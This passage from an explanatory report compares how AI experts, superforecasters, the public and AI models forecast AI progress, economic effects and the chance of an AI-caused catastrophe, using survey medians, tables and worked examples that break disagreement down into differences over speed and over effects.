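Some individuals' answers changed much more than these averages did. The institute reports that 74% of the 264 stayed within one point of their earlier answer, but one point is almost three times the original gap between the groups, so someone could move by twice that gap and still be counted in the 74%. Another 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by more than a point. These large changes mostly cancelled out, and the averages don't show whether the spread of opinion shrank.

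The experts' answers did cluster more. The share of experts who rated level 8, a "technology of the century", most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8.

New AI systems are a plausible cause of these changes, but the panel's results can't prove it. The institute had published the first wave's results by November 2025, so members who answered again the next spring could have seen the earlier averages and moved towards them, as the students did in RAND's Delphi experiments. That could explain why the groups drew closer, but not why both groups' averages rose.

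The superforecasters had come to expect a bigger effect from AI while remaining the most optimistic group, so a rise on this scale doesn't mean a rise in fear. In the same wave, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. It also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens this century, the superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, though the definition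 and many of the participants were different.

Even these revised forecasts can quickly go out of date. When wave 8 opened, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success took a person about an hour and a half. Experts and superforecasters expected this to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported slightly over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

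In wave 5 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's short summary gave a very different picture from its full report. By July, an AI model had drawn level with superforecasters on the test, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

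Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. It may have, but a single survey can't show that without earlier answers from the same researchers, or at least from people chosen in the same way.

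### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026, wave 9 included a question about a catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts under slow and rapid progress. The middle column, with no assumption about progress, comes from the institute's later post on automated forecasts.

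| Chance of an AI catastrophe | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity. The answer would matter a great deal to policy because it determines whether governments can safely wait for a warning.

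The text of the institute's summary gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether their gap with the superforecasters has closed since 2022. It gives both groups' medians for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the superforecasters were more worried, with a median of 70% against the experts' 62%, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. But people can agree that AI will cause serious accidents and still disagree about whether it could kill 800 million people.

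The experts' figures are lower than those from the 2022 tournament:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Panel experts, 2026 | Experts, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 10% | 20% |

On AI, the panel's experts are almost exactly halfway between the two 2022 groups in log-odds. On catastrophes from any cause, they are close to the 2022 superforecasters. The two surveys differed in their participants and methods, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 12% came from AI specialists who had volunteered for a project about threats to humanity, while the panel's median also includes economists and policy researchers. The 2022 participants had spent months discussing these dangers, whereas the panel's members had answered a monthly survey that also asked them to consider slow and rapid scenarios.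 The surveys used almost the same death toll, but their wording about AI's role was not identical.

The later figure is less than half the earlier one, most likely because the experts were chosen differently. AI advanced faster between 2022 and 2026 than both groups expected, which should have raised estimates if it changed them at all. The gap in the tournament therefore probably arose in part because the experts it attracted differed from experts in general. Only repeat forecasts from the 2022 participants could show how much of the difference between the two figures comes from the choice of experts.

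Wave 9 also shows how much a question's wording matters when an event is supposed to settle an argument. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but it didn't count because the models had already been released.

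The next wave, which ran until 7 July, covered the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasters in every group expected life satisfaction to barely change in either case. The experts who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid progress thus also expected it to make lives much longer, which an assessment limited to risks would not have shown.

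In September the institute also began publishing forecasts by four AI models. Their median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the panel experts' figures. For 2050, Claude Opus 5's forecast was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%, a gap of 1.7 in log-odds, nearly as wide as the one between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022. The models' forecasts aren't fully independent of the human ones, since the models were probably trained on many of the same arguments and published estimates.

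### Agreement on biological risk

Experts and superforecasters have been closer on a more specific danger. In a separate study, the institute asked superforecasters and biology specialists how much AI would increase the risk of man-made epidemics, and their answers were fairly similar. Agreement may be easier on this subject because forecasters can break the question into steps, such as whether AI can help a novice with laboratory work, and researchers can test some of those steps now.

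But forecasters who agreed with each other were still sometimes wrong. Epoch AI cites research in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much help AI could give. Participants in the AI Digest survey made a similar mistake when they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

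Forecasters have generally underestimated how well AI performs on tests, but not how much it helps people in practice, as measured in trials. Someone who looks at test scores and someone who looks at trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the forecasters worried too little.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

Murphy and colleagues also used the panel's forecasts to separate experts' personal uncertainty from the disagreement between them, as in the expert surveys on ice sheets. For many questions, panel members give their median forecast and their 25th and 75th percentiles. Personal uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between experts for 51%.

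If the total variance of the combined forecast is 100, its standard deviation is 10. If the experts came to agree completely on their central forecasts but stayed as unsure as before, the variance would fall to 49 and the standard deviation to 7. The combined forecast would therefore be only 30% narrower.

People usually give ranges that are too narrow, so the true share of uncertainty may be more than 49%. The split is also an average over many questions, from electricity use to scientific papers. It doesn't cover the chance of catastrophe, because someone who answers "5%" hasn't given a range.

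### Disagreement about speed and disagreement about effects

Experts may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the world. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate these two disagreements. The survey covered academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave a probability for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy both without assuming a scenario and under each one.

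The median general forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, somewhat above official projections. Economists' forecasts varied much more when they had to assume rapid AI progress. Their median forecast was then 3.5% annual growth by 2050, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55%. Much of the apparent agreement about growth existed because most respondents gave the rapid scenario limited weight.

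Such answers can reveal the source of a disagreement. Suppose there are only two scenarios and two economists, Nora and Sam.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if slow | Growth if rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Sam | 40% | 2% | 8% | 4.4% |

Nora's overall forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2%, and Sam's is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4%, a gap of 2.2 points. If both used a 30% chance of rapid progress, the average of their two figures, but kept their own views of its effects, Nora's forecast would be 2.3% and Sam's 3.8%, a gap of 1.5 points. If they instead kept their own probabilities but agreed that rapid progress would bring 5.5% growth, the forecasts would be 2.7% and 3.4%, a gap of 0.7 points. These two gaps add up to the original 2.2 points, so about two-thirds of the disagreement is over the effects of AI and a third is over its speed.

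Karger and colleagues analyzed the variance among all their experts instead of a single gap. They concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI. This goes against a common view, which they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that economists and technologists differ mostly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. They also found much more disagreement within each group than between groups.

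The method may overstate the role of effects. The scenarios end in 2030, but some of the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until 2030 may expect very different progress afterward, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about effects. The rapid scenario is also broad enough for one person to imagine an excellent assistant and another to imagine a replacement for nearly every worker.

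Nobody has published the same calculation for catastrophic risk, but wave 9 allows a rough check. Two people might both accept the median expert's figures for 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but disagree about speed. If one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and slow progress 20%, and the other reverses these odds, their overall estimates would be 8.4% and 3.6%, a gap of 0.9 in log-odds. Even this strong disagreement about speed would produce only half of the 2022 gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe. The other half would have to come from different beliefs about what capable AI would do, which faster progress on benchmarks can't settle.
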